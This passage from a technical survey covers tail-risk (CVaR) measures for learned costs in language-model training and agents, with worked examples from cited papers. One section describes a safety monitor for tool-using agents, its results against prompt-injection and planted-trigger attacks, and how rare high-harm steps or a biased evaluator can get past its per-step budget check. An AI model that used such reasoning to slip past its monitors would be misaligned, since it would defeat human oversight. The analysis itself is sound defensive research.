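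Once $\delta$ exceeds 0.5, short selling no longer pays and the investor simply holds B. This works because errors in returns hurt more when positions are larger. If the set adds the same margin to every option, the reported risk becomes more cautious but the ranking stays the same. An operator choosing among ten versions would still pick the one with the luckiest test. (Retesting the winner on fresh requests would at least give an unbiased figure for it.)

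### Pessimistic training

Versions of this idea for language models make the learned reward itself pessimistic about whatever the policy is drawn to. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, first train an ordinary reward model on comparisons. They then repeat the following steps:

1. Draw 64 responses to each prompt from the original model and keep the one with the highest reward.
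2. Adjust the reward model so that these winners score lower relative to ordinary responses.
3. In the same adjustment, penalise the reward model for predicting the human comparisons badly.

The last step stops the model from marking everything down. A high score survives only if the comparisons support it. Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, using a language model with a billion parameters. A larger model judged how often the resulting summaries beat ones written by people:

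| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 193 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114 |

Without a KL penalty, optimising the ordinary reward ruined the model, but optimising the pessimistic reward did not. However, the best pessimistic result was hardly better than the result from the ordinary reward with a KL penalty. That penalised policy ended at a KL of 9.2, the same as that of a policy that always gives one response that originally had a 1-in-10,000 chance. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the pessimistic method had a clearer lead, scoring 98.3 against 91.8.

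Unlike an estimated variance, this kind of pessimism can apply to responses missing from the comparisons, but only if they are sampled during training. A one-in-10,000 response appears among 64 draws for about one prompt in 156, and training lowers its score only if it is the one selected. Both experiments measured average quality, so they don't show whether the method prevents rare harms. The accompanying theorem assumes that the model can represent the true reward, and it guarantees only that the result is nearly as good as policies that the data cover.

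*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method splits the comparisons into several parts and trains one copy of the model on each. It then combines this ensemble by basing each response's probability on the lowest probability that any copy assigns to it.

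In their tests, ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse, while the ensemble improved and levelled off. They also compared it with two other pessimistic methods, whose guarantees require knowledge of how the responses in the data came about. Win rates against the model before training, each at its best point, were:

| Model | Ensemble | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
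|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The theory behind the method does not closely match these experiments. Barla and colleagues prove their guarantee only for a finite table of prompts and responses. With 1,000 of each and 95% confidence, their formula requires 84 copies, but they used two or three. On the 7-billion-parameter models, more copies made the results worse because each had less data to learn from. To save time, they also took the minimum token by token in the large experiments, whereas the proof takes it over whole responses.

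Taking the minimum is attractive for rare harms because, if a harm appears in only one part of the data, the copy trained on that part can suppress it alone. If the harm appears in no part, every copy may leave its probability about the same as in the original model, and the minimum would then be about the same too.

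## How do cost errors build up over a sequence of decisions?

The examples so far give each request a single cost. An agent that handles a complaint or edits a company's code takes many steps, and each step can add a cost and change what happens next. There are two main ways to apply CVaR to such a sequence, and errors in the cost affect them very differently.

### Static and nested CVaR

Suppose the harm in the running example happens in two stages. One conversation in 100 reaches a fragile state, for instance because the agent has obtained a customer's payment details. One in 100 of those conversations then ends in the harm, which has a cost of 1,000, so the harm still happens once in 10,000 conversations.

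Static CVaR adds up the costs of a whole conversation and takes the tail once. At $\alpha = 0.01$ this gives 10, as before. Nested CVaR takes the tail at every step, working backwards from the end. If $V_t(s)$ is the risk from step $t$ onwards in state $s$, then

$$V_t(s) = c(s,a) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V_{t+1}(s')\big).$$

In the fragile state, the worst 1% of outcomes is the harm, so the risk there is 1,000. At the start, the worst 1% of next states is the fragile state, so the nested CVaR is 1,000 too. It would still be 1,000 if the harm required six such stages in a row and so happened once in a trillion conversations.

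Now let the agent hand over to a person when it reaches the fragile state, at a certain cost of 20:

| Measure at α = 0.01 | Carry on | Hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR, computed at the start | 10 | 20 |
| CVaR computed again in the fragile state | 1,000 | 20 |
| Nested CVaR, computed at the start | 1,000 | 20 |

At the start, carrying on has the lower static CVaR. The fragile conversations make up the entire worst 1%, so static CVaR is their average cost, which is 10 for carrying on and 20 for handing over. But if the agent recomputes CVaR in the fragile state, the new worst 1% consists only of cases where carrying on leads to harm, so the agent hands over instead.

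A policy is time-consistent if it is optimal at the start and remains optimal at every later stage, given what has happened so far. Shapiro and Li (2026) point out in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that nested formulations have this property and static CVaR does not. They add that consistency depends on how one measures risk at the later stages. In the example, an agent that used a tail mass of 1 in the fragile state would compare plain averages there and keep to the static plan. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a general result of this kind, in which the tail mass varies over time, but notes that the right sequence of tail masses is hard to derive.

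Shapiro and Li note that, among coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the cost, only the mean and the worst case can be split exactly into step-by-step measures, so static CVaR cannot. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), if coherence is not required, the only other measure that can be split this way is the entropic risk measure, which averages exponentials of the cost.

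Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, recommend static CVaR where bad situations only cost more, as in finance, and nested CVaR where a catastrophe is unacceptable. Their example is an unmanned helicopter that must not crash even if its controls fail, which could happen at any moment. But a nested CVaR can be 1,000 whether the chance of harm is one in 10,000 or one in a trillion. Another advantage of static CVaR is that an operator can check it directly against records of complete conversations.

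### From one step to many

If the learned cost of every step is within $\varepsilon$ of the true cost, static and nested CVaR are each off by at most $H\varepsilon$ over $H$ steps. Static CVaR has this bound because the total cost of every conversation is off by at most $H\varepsilon$. Nested CVaR is computed backward from the last step, which contributes an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Each earlier step passes on the error from later steps without magnifying it and adds at most $\varepsilon$ of its own. With an error of at most 0.1 per step, either measure is off by at most 5 over 50 steps.

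When the error is small only on average, the reweighting form shows the difference. For static CVaR, the adversary has one budget for the whole path: the factors it applies along the way can multiply to at most $1/\alpha$. For nested CVaR, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* sets out, it can multiply each transition probability by up to $1/\alpha$, and it gets a fresh allowance at every step. Over $H$ random transitions, the probability of a path can therefore grow by a factor of $\alpha^{-H}$. If $e$ is the error in the total cost of an episode,

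$$|\text{static error}| \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}|e|, \qquad |\text{nested error}| \le \frac{1}{\alpha^{H}}\,\mathbb{E}|e|.$$

A missed harm at the end of a chain of rare events reaches both limits. In this table $\alpha = 0.1$, each event in the chain has probability 0.1, and the model scores the harm of cost 1,000 as 0:

| Steps in the chain | Mean error | Static CVaR error | Nested CVaR error | Nested error ÷ mean error |
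|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Over five steps, static CVaR multiplies the mean error by 10 and nested CVaR multiplies it by 100,000. The nested CVaR would be entirely wrong even with a mean error of 0.01, which would look excellent in a test report.

Such extreme factors arise only when the error lies at the end of a path on which nearly every transition is about as rare as the tail mass. If five coin flips led to the harm instead, the adversary could at most double each probability, and the factor would be 32. An error that is the same in every episode isn't magnified at all. Du and colleagues bound the factor by the inverse of the probability of the least likely state that a policy can reach. A short task with few random branches is therefore fairly safe, but an agent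 on the open internet can reach states of almost any rarity.

(Du and colleagues have an exponent of $H-1$ because their first state is fixed and their rewards depend only on the current state and action, so the last transition has no effect.)

They study learning unknown transition probabilities when the rewards are known, and in that setting the factor is sometimes unavoidable. They construct a chain of states, each of which leads to the next with a small probability $\mu$ and otherwise to a safe end. In the last state, the learner chooses between actions that differ slightly in how often they turn out badly. The nested value depends mainly on this choice, but with $\mu = 0.2$ and five states, the learner reaches it only once in 625 episodes on average. For other cases, they prove that any method needs a number of episodes proportional to $1/\alpha^{H-1}$, a factor of 10,000 for five steps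 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

For average squared errors, the same factor appears in *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (2023), where the proof converts errors on the states a policy usually visits into errors on the states nested CVaR emphasises. For root-mean-square errors, the factor is the square root of this, or 100 instead of 10,000.

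### A critic that learns from its own forecasts

An agent usually can't wait until the end of a long episode to learn what an action cost, so it relies on a cost critic to predict it. The critic learns by bootstrapping, which means that its training targets include its own predictions, so errors in those predictions become part of the targets.

Suppose that after training, the forecast for every state and action still differs from its target by up to $\varepsilon$, and let $E$ be the largest error in any forecast. The target contains an error of at most $\gamma E$, so

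$$E \le \varepsilon + \gamma E, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad E \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the error can grow a hundredfold. Suppose every step has a cost of 0.1 forever, so the true discounted total is 10. A critic that always forecasts 0 misses each target by 0.1. Its squared loss is only 0.01, but its forecast of the total is off by 10.

The growth reaches this limit only if the errors have the same sign. Independent errors that average zero would partly cancel, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ their typical size would grow about sevenfold. But a critic that helps to choose actions tends to err in one direction, because of the optimiser's curse. Suppose every state has ten equally costly actions, and each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest forecast is then too low by 1.5 on average.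 If the target always uses the lowest forecast for the next state, this shortfall feeds into the next update, and the total shortfall can reach about 150 unless the forecast hits a floor of zero first.

The tail factor comes on top. For a critic that predicts a whole distribution of costs, let $\varepsilon$ be the average gap between the quantiles of its prediction and those of its target. The predicted distribution can then be off by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ on average over the quantiles, and its CVaR by

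$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the combined factor is 10,000, so an average error of 0.001 per update could produce a CVaR error of 10, which is as large as the whole risk in the running example.

Small training errors are weak evidence that the critic is accurate on states outside the training data. When the agent changes its policy, it visits states that are rare or missing in those data. Even a policy that departs from the old one in 1% of steps has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, and the agent may then be in a state the critic was never fitted on.

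Because of the optimiser's curse, the agent also tends to end up in states whose cost the critic underestimates. If the old policy visited such a state once in 10,000 steps and the new policy visits it once in 100, the critic's error there adds a hundred times as much to the mean error, before any tail factor is applied. Bootstrapping then spreads the error to well-covered states that lead there, because their targets include the wrong forecast. New data can correct the critic, but if the harm is rare, the correction may come only after the harm has happened.

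### The remaining budget

A policy that minimises static CVaR has to depend on the cost already incurred. For a fixed threshold $t$ in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the agent minimises the expected excess $\mathbb{E}[(C-t)_+]$. The effect of a further cost on this excess depends on the remaining budget $y$, which is $t$ minus the costs so far.

In the fragile state with $y = 20$, handing over uses up exactly what is left of the budget and causes no excess, while carrying on has an expected excess of $0.01 \times 980 = 9.8$, so the agent should hand over. With $y = 0$, handing over adds 20 and carrying on adds 10 on average, so the agent should carry on. Once high earlier costs have used up the budget, every further unit of cost counts in full, so a static-CVaR agent stops being cautious and minimises the mean.

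Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that an optimal policy needs to know only $y$ and the ordinary state. Some problems don't need $y$. In *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), the only decision is when to stop, and the payoff depends only on the time and state at that moment, so there is no running total to track.

Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, use the remaining budget in a learning algorithm. Earlier methods gave the agent a single score at the end of an episode, its excess over the threshold. At $\alpha = 0.1$ that score is zero in roughly 90% of episodes, so the agent learns little from them. Kim and Min split the expected excess into two quantities that the agent can update at every step. In terms of costs (they use rewards), these are:

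- $G_t(s,y,a)$, the probability that the cost still to come exceeds $y$;
- $F_t(s,y,a)$, the expected cost still to come, counting only the cases in which it exceeds $y$.

The expected excess is $F - yG$, and the agent picks the action that makes it smallest. After a step with cost $c$, the budget falls to $y - c$, which gives

$$G_t(s,y,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_{t+1}(s',y-c,a')\big],$$
$$F_t(s,y,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[F_{t+1}(s',y-c,a') + c\,G_{t+1}(s',y-c,a')\big].$$

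The last term weights a cost incurred now by the probability that the episode will end in the tail. We can check the recursion on the two-stage harm with $t = 0$. An agent that carries on in the fragile state has $G = 0.01$ and $F = 10$. The first step incurs no cost and leads to the fragile state once in 100 conversations, so at the start $G = 0.0001$ and $F = 0.1$. Dividing the expected excess of 0.1 by $\alpha = 0.01$ gives the static CVaR of 10. Kim and Min assume that totals have a continuous distribution. This is false for a safety cost that is usually zero, but these two equations hold without that assumption.

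They tested the method at $\alpha = 0.1$ in two small environments with lookup tables instead of neural networks. The first is a decision tree in which the agent chooses up to twice between a risky and a safe action. The second is a grid with obstacles, where 30% of moves go in the wrong direction. The table gives the average total reward over the worst 10% of episodes, so higher is better:

| Environment | Policy that maximises the mean | Predictive CVaR Q-learning | Best possible |
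|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

The method achieved about 90% of the possible improvement in the tree but only half in the grid. An older CVaR method learned less steadily in both. In the grid, Kim and Min also had to start training from a policy that maximises the mean, because otherwise the agent failed to find a good route. Learning from the worst episodes teaches it little about how to succeed. The training targets for $F$ contain the agent's own estimates of both $F$ and $G$, so an error in the predicted tail probability also distorts the predicted cost.

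When costs are learned, errors can also enter the agent's record of how much it has already spent, and even a perfect forecast of future costs would not prevent the resulting mistakes. Suppose an agent in the fragile state has used its whole budget, but its record shows 20 left because the learned cost missed an earlier harm. It hands over, with an expected excess of 20, when carrying on would have reduced the expected excess to 10. If the learned cost was instead too high, an agent with 20 left may have a record that shows nothing left. It then carries on, with an expected excess of 9.8, when handing over would have avoided any excess.

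### An exact record with a learned forecast

Two systems from November 2026 keep a running budget, but only one can record its spending exactly. In *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider a router that assigns each incoming task to one of several language models. The cost is money, and the provider reports the exact charge after each call. Service ends with the first call that reaches or exceeds the total budget, so one unexpectedly long response can leave all later tasks unserved.

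The router knows the prices and the length of the prompt before a call, but not the length of the response. It forecasts the length coarsely:

1. Divide the possible lengths into $2^K$ intervals, usually four.
2. For each boundary, estimate the probability that the response will be longer, and add an allowance for uncertainty.
3. Take the first boundary at which this upper estimate is no more than a chosen tail mass $\alpha$.
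4. Convert that length into a conservative cost.

The router then picks the model that best balances its estimated chance of solving the task against this cost. The weight on the cost rises after expensive calls and falls after cheap ones. After a failure, the router retries only if another attempt still looks worthwhile.

Qin and colleagues prove that the conservative cost is at least the VaR of the call's true cost, and that the excess is of order

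$$2^{-K} + \sqrt{K/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of past calls to that model. More intervals give a finer forecast but require more estimates from the same data. The theorem assumes well-calibrated probability estimates, which the deployed version need not have, because it reuses data and tunes its allowances. It also covers only single calls, not the number of tasks that the router will solve.

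In an audit of actual calls, the target on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was for 76% of calls to cost no more than forecast. 87.6% did with four intervals, but only 71.5% did with 32. A VaR also doesn't limit the size of an overrun. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, more than 99.9% of calls cost no more than forecast with two intervals, but the rare overruns were on average about twelve times larger than with four.

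The method helped most when money was short:

| Test | Budget | Solved by the router | Solved by the best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (400 problems) | $0.025 | 216.2 | 100.8 |
| MATH500 | $0.60 | 387.0 | 384.4 |
| GPQA (358 questions) | $0.025 | 85.0 | 29.8 |
| GPQA | $1.00 | 268.6 | 269.4 |

In a separate test on a public routing benchmark, Qin and colleagues changed only the cost forecast. The tail forecast scored 8% higher than a forecast of the mean at a budget of $5, and practically the same at $80. Against a commercial router on coding problems, the new router solved 682 of 844 for $0.81, while the commercial router's default setting solved 623 for $22.86. However, the commercial router's cost-saving setting solved 732 for $1.62, more than the new router managed at any budget. (Failed calls held back the new router at the larger budgets.)

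Qin and colleagues also show that whether caution helps depends on how many decisions remain. In their example, the budget is 7.5. A risky model solves every task and costs 1 with probability 0.8 or 9 with probability 0.2, while a predictable model solves 75% of tasks and always costs 4. The risky model solves more tasks and costs less on average, and it is the best first choice when one or two tasks remain. With three to six tasks, the predictable model is the better first choice, because an expensive call would end service for the remaining tasks. With seven or more, the risky model is best again, because the 4 spent on one predictable call could cover several risky calls that cost 1 each.

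### A record that is itself learned

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, apply a shared budget to harm. Their system watches an agent that uses tools such as email or file access. It scores each step with fixed rules and a language model that acts as a safety evaluator, and it subtracts the scores from a budget of 20 for the whole task. Before each step, it works as follows:

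1. Sample 200 possible outputs for the proposed action and score each one.
2. Average roughly the worst 5% of the scores, with slightly more weight on higher ones.
3. Allow the step if this average fits within the remaining budget.
4. Otherwise go back and try another action. If the retries fail too, return a safe standard response and stop.

Pan and colleagues give no formal guarantee, and the check does not limit the CVaR of the whole task. By their rules, a critical and irreversible action with an external target scores about 47.5. Suppose a step has a one-in-100 chance of this score and otherwise scores almost nothing. Its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is about 9.5, so the step passes. Over twenty such steps, the chance that at least one gets the high score is 18%, and the CVaR of the total is more than twice the budget. Long, harmless tasks have the opposite problem. A safe read operation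 scores 0.4, so fifty of them would use up the budget.

In the experiments, the system clearly reduced successful attacks. The first three rows are averages over four language models on one benchmark, and the last row is for GPT-4o on another:

| Attack | No defence | With the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the user's prompt | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| Malicious instructions in tool outputs | 48.6% | 29.7% |
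| Hidden trigger planted in the agent's plan | 85.2% | 35.2% |
| AgentDojo benchmark, GPT-4o | 47.5% | 3.9% |

On the first benchmark, task success without attacks stayed about the same (63.6% compared with 61.8%), but the system needed 2.3 times as much computation. For attacks in the user's prompt, removing the budget raised the attack success rate to about 85%, replacing the tail average with a plain average raised it to 79%, and removing the extra weight on higher scores raised it to 62.5%. The last increase is hard to explain, because the published weights differ by only about 5% within the worst 5%.

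An error in the evaluator's scores affects both the check and the record, since both depend on those scores. Pan and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the scores, and attack success rose by less than half a percentage point, while task success without attacks fell to 59.4%. Random errors largely average out over 200 samples. An evaluator that consistently scores one kind of harm as safe would be much worse, because the harmful step would pass the check without reducing the budget, leaving later steps with more budget than they should have.

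The reported rates of false alarms and missed risks, 36.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, repeat the benchmark results and do not measure how often the evaluator misjudges a step. For every defence in that comparison, the false-alarm rate is exactly 100% minus the task success rate, and the miss rate equals the attack success rate. Even the undefended agent, which flags nothing, has a "false-alarm" rate of 43.3%.

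## What can comparisons and ratings by people reveal about tail costs?

Most learned costs for language models ultimately come from human judgements, which developers usually collect by asking people to compare two answers to the same prompt. These comparisons leave out much of the information needed to estimate the tail.

### From choices to costs

Let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ be the Bradley–Terry probability that a person picks an answer as the worse of two when its cost is higher by $x$. To fit a cost model, developers minimise

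$$-\sum_i \ln \sigma\big(\hat C(\text{worse}_i) - \hat C(\text{better}_i)\big),$$

which makes the choices that people actually made as likely as possible. If 73% of people pick the same answer, the best-fitting difference in cost is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. If 90% pick it, the difference is 2.2, and at 99.9% it is 6.9.

Comparisons measure the difference in cost between two answers by how often people disagree about which is worse. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out the assumption behind this in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*: each annotator judges an answer by its true value plus a personal bias, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. When nobody disagrees, the data give only a lower limit on the difference in cost. After 100 unanimous votes, the rule of three puts the share of dissenters below 3%, so the difference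 is at least 3.5 but could be 10 or 1,000.

Few data sets have even 100 votes on a pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public ranking of chatbots, in which 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, or about 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling data set, each answer appears in only one comparison, so its score has to come mostly from its resemblance to other answers. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's predicted choice probabilities still approach the true ones as the data grow. But they measure error as an average over comparisons, which a mistake about a rare harm hardly affects.

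### A free constant for every prompt

If people only compare answers to the same prompt, one can add any number $b(x)$ to the cost of every answer to prompt $x$ without changing a single predicted choice. Each prompt can have a different number. Suppose half of a system's requests ask how to cook rice and half ask how much of a medicine to take, and the system gives a better and a worse answer to each equally often:

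| Answer | True cost | Another fit to the same comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rice, better | 0 | 0 |
| Rice, worse | 2 | 2 |
| Medicine, better | 5 | 0 |
| Medicine, worse | 6 | 1 |

Both columns predict that 88% of people will pick out the worse rice answer and 73% the worse medicine answer. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the true tail is the worse medicine answer, with a CVaR of 6, but the tail in the other fit is the worse rice answer, with a CVaR of 2.

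An operator who can fix only one of the two prompts, so that the system always gives its better answer to that prompt, would choose the wrong one by relying on the other fit. Fixing the medicine prompt lowers the true CVaR to 5, while fixing the rice prompt leaves it at 6. Under the other fit, fixing the rice prompt lowers the CVaR to 1, while fixing the medicine prompt leaves it at 2.

Ordinary training doesn't have this problem. The constants add the same amount, $\mathbb{E}[b(x)]$, to the mean cost of every policy, so they cancel when one compares policies on the same prompts. They also cancel if one takes the CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages, because CVaR is translation invariant. They matter once answers to different prompts compete for a place in the tail. (A real network doesn't set the constants at random. They follow from how it generalises, but the comparisons can't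 correct them.)

People could also compare answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues recommend this for getting better reward models. It also helps with tail costs, because if enough comparisons link all the prompts, only one constant is left undetermined. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes that constant by making all the scores sum to zero. That is enough for a ranking, but a cost of 0 then means average for the set, and adding terrible answers to the set would lower the cost of all the others.

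### A zero point from safety labels

A better zero point comes from asking people whether each answer is harmful at all. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers label an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The workers then ranked answers to the same prompt, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. With $s = +1$ for a harmful answer and $s = -1$ for a harmless one, each pair adds the following to the loss of the cost model:

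$$-\ln\sigma\big(\hat C(\text{worse}) - \hat C(\text{better})\big) - \ln\sigma\big(s_{\text{worse}}\,\hat C(\text{worse})\big) - \ln\sigma\big(s_{\text{better}}\,\hat C(\text{better})\big).$$

The last two terms are also Bradley–Terry comparisons. Dai and colleagues imagine a virtual answer to each prompt that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Labeling an answer harmful then means judging it worse than the virtual one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) treats safety labels the same way.

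In the example, the labels would expose the wrong fit. If the better medicine answer really has a cost of 5, then 99.3% of people would call it harmful, whereas the other fit predicts 50%. Assuming that the Bradley–Terry model is right, the different kinds of data allow an operator to do the following:

| Data | Rank policies by mean cost | Rank by CVaR per prompt, averaged | Rank by CVaR over all prompts | Check a budget |
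|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons within prompts | yes | yes | no | no |
| Comparisons that link all prompts | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Comparisons within prompts and safety labels | yes | yes | yes | yes |

However, labels measure how sure people are that an answer is harmful, not how harmful it is. If 99% of people would call a mild insult harmful, the labels push its cost towards 4.6. If only 60% notice that a medical answer could kill someone, the labels push its cost towards 0.4. Comparing the two answers directly could correct this, but Safe RLHF only compares answers to the same prompt.

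The crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 66.5% of the time. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds of the project ranked 70.4% of test pairs correctly and gave 85.8% of answers a cost with the correct sign. Over those rounds, the share of harmful answers to a set of test prompts, many designed to provoke harm, fell from 53% to 2.45% according to human labels. A model that misclassifies about 14% of answers would be poor at measuring a harm rate this low, though its error rate may be lower on the final system's answers, which are mostly safe.

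Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a learned cost of at most 0. This was hard to enforce in training, so they limited the average cost instead. Since safe answers have negative costs, the average can be 0 when 90% of answers are at −1 and 10% are at +9.

### Changes of scale

Replacing the average with CVaR prevents this kind of offsetting, but the cost model must then do more than order outcomes correctly. The ranking of systems stays the same if every cost $C$ becomes $aC + b$ with $a > 0$, because CVaR is translation invariant and positively homogeneous. Other increasing transformations can reverse it.

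The logarithm is a realistic example. In the original form of the Bradley–Terry model, which Sun and colleagues also give, the probability of picking answer $a$ over answer $b$ is $u(a)/(u(a)+u(b))$, and the fitted score is $\ln u$. If people pick answers in proportion to their harm, then $u$ is the harm and the learned cost is its logarithm. Suppose that system A has a harm of 1,000 on 0.5% of requests and 10 on another 1%, while system B has a harm of 400 on 2%. All other requests have a harm of 1. At $\alpha = 0.01$:

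| System | VaR of harm | CVaR of harm | VaR of log harm | CVaR of log harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 505 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| B | 400 | 400 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

B has the lower CVaR of harm, but A has the lower CVaR of log harm. A has the lower VaR in both cases, and undoing the logarithm returns the original VaRs of 10 for A and 400 for B. The same holds for any continuous increasing function $h$, because the request at the threshold stays the same and $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(h(C)) = h(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C))$. An operator who trusts only the order of the learned costs can therefore find the answer at the threshold, read it and judge how bad it is. For CVaR, somebody would have to judge the sizes of all the harms beyond the threshold.

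Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, because it is used to identify good ones. They therefore propose replacing Bradley–Terry with an ordinary classifier. Their argument holds for choosing the best of several answers, but not for estimating a tail average or even a plain average.

Bradley–Terry provides sizes as well as an order, but the sizes depend on the assumed distribution of people's biases. If the biases follow a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, as in the older Thurstone model, a 73% vote means a difference of 0.61 and a 99.9% vote a difference of 3.09. The second difference is 5 times the first, compared with 6.9 times under Bradley–Terry. The two models give nearly the same relative sizes for close votes but different ones for lopsided votes, which severe harms tend to get.

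### Fine-tuning on the worst answers

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, apply CVaR to a learned reward in a simple way. In each round of training, their method does the following:

1. Sample a batch of prompts and let the model complete each one.
2. Score the completions with a fixed reward model.
3. Keep only the completions with the lowest returns and update the model on those.

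At first the method keeps the whole batch, so that the model also learns from successes. The share it keeps then falls steadily to $\alpha$.

They tested risk-averse training on completing film reviews positively and on completing toxic comments harmlessly. For film reviews with the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original GPT-2, −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. The risk-averse version also scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on the two toxicity tasks, with 2.06 against 1.69 on one and 2.83 against 2.56 on the other. These scores are averages over the hardest prompts, not over the worst completions, so they don't show how bad the remaining failures are.

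The scores come from automatic classifiers, which can reward text that most readers would find incoherent. In one published example, the prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which scored 0.69.

A batch contains many prompts, so the constants from the rice and medicine example could affect which completions the method keeps. A reward model trained only on comparisons within prompts would have this problem. These classifiers avoid it because they score each text on its own.

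*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages, so the constants don't affect which policy is best. The drawback is that a prompt whose answers are all dangerous gets no more weight than a harmless one. The paper's main aim is a single model whose caution users can adjust. The model receives $\alpha$ as an input, and a small second network learns the threshold $t$ in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for each prompt and each $\alpha$.

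They trained a model with 70 million parameters at tail masses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested it at values in between. This table gives results on a safety task, with the learned cost multiplied by −1 and averaged over the worst $\alpha$ of answers, so higher is safer:

| Training | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| None, but the prompt states the risk level | 0.98 | 1.63 |
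| At 0.9 only | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| At 0.1 only | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Separate model for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model did almost as well as a separate model for each setting. A model trained only at 0.1 also did, scoring within 0.1 of the others in both columns, with standard deviations of about 0.2, so there was little reason to choose a less cautious setting on this task. On film reviews at $\alpha = 0.8$, the adjustable model scored 0.90 and the most cautious one 0.79, but results varied between runs by more than this difference.

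To check the learned cost, Liu and colleagues had a much larger language model rate the safety of the answers. It rated the separate models' answers safer than the adjustable model's slightly more than half the time, which supports the finding that they are about equally good. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learned rewards and costs are imperfect proxies for human judgement, and that they have no rule for choosing $\alpha$. They also didn't train at any tail mass below 0.1. At 0.01, only one sampled answer in a hundred would fall in a prompt's tail, so training would need hundreds of answers per prompt.

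### Constraining the whole distribution

A developer can require the new policy to be at least as safe as a reference policy at every quantile, instead of limiting only one number. This condition, $\mathrm{VaR}_u(\hat C_{\text{new}}) \le \mathrm{VaR}_u(\hat C_{\text{ref}})$ for all $u$, is called first-order stochastic dominance. If it holds, every distortion risk measure is no higher for the new policy than for the reference.

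Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, base a method on this idea, called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Exact dominance is difficult to optimise, so RAD adds up the improvements over all quantiles, with weights $\phi(u)$, and requires the total to reach a target $\kappa$:

$$G = \int_0^1 \phi(u)\,\big[\mathrm{VaR}_u(\hat C_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{VaR}_u(\hat C_{\text{new}})\big]_+\,du \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

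The weights determine which measure RAD targets, such as the mean or CVaR. During training, RAD estimates the quantiles from sampled answers and treats $G$ as the cost of transporting one distribution onto the other. This cost has a smooth approximation that the training algorithm can optimize.

The link to spectral measures follows from splitting each difference between quantiles into its positive and negative parts. If $L$ is the same integral with the two policies swapped, so that it adds up the quantiles that got worse, then

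$$\rho_\phi(\hat C_{\text{ref}}) - \rho_\phi(\hat C_{\text{new}}) = G - L.$$

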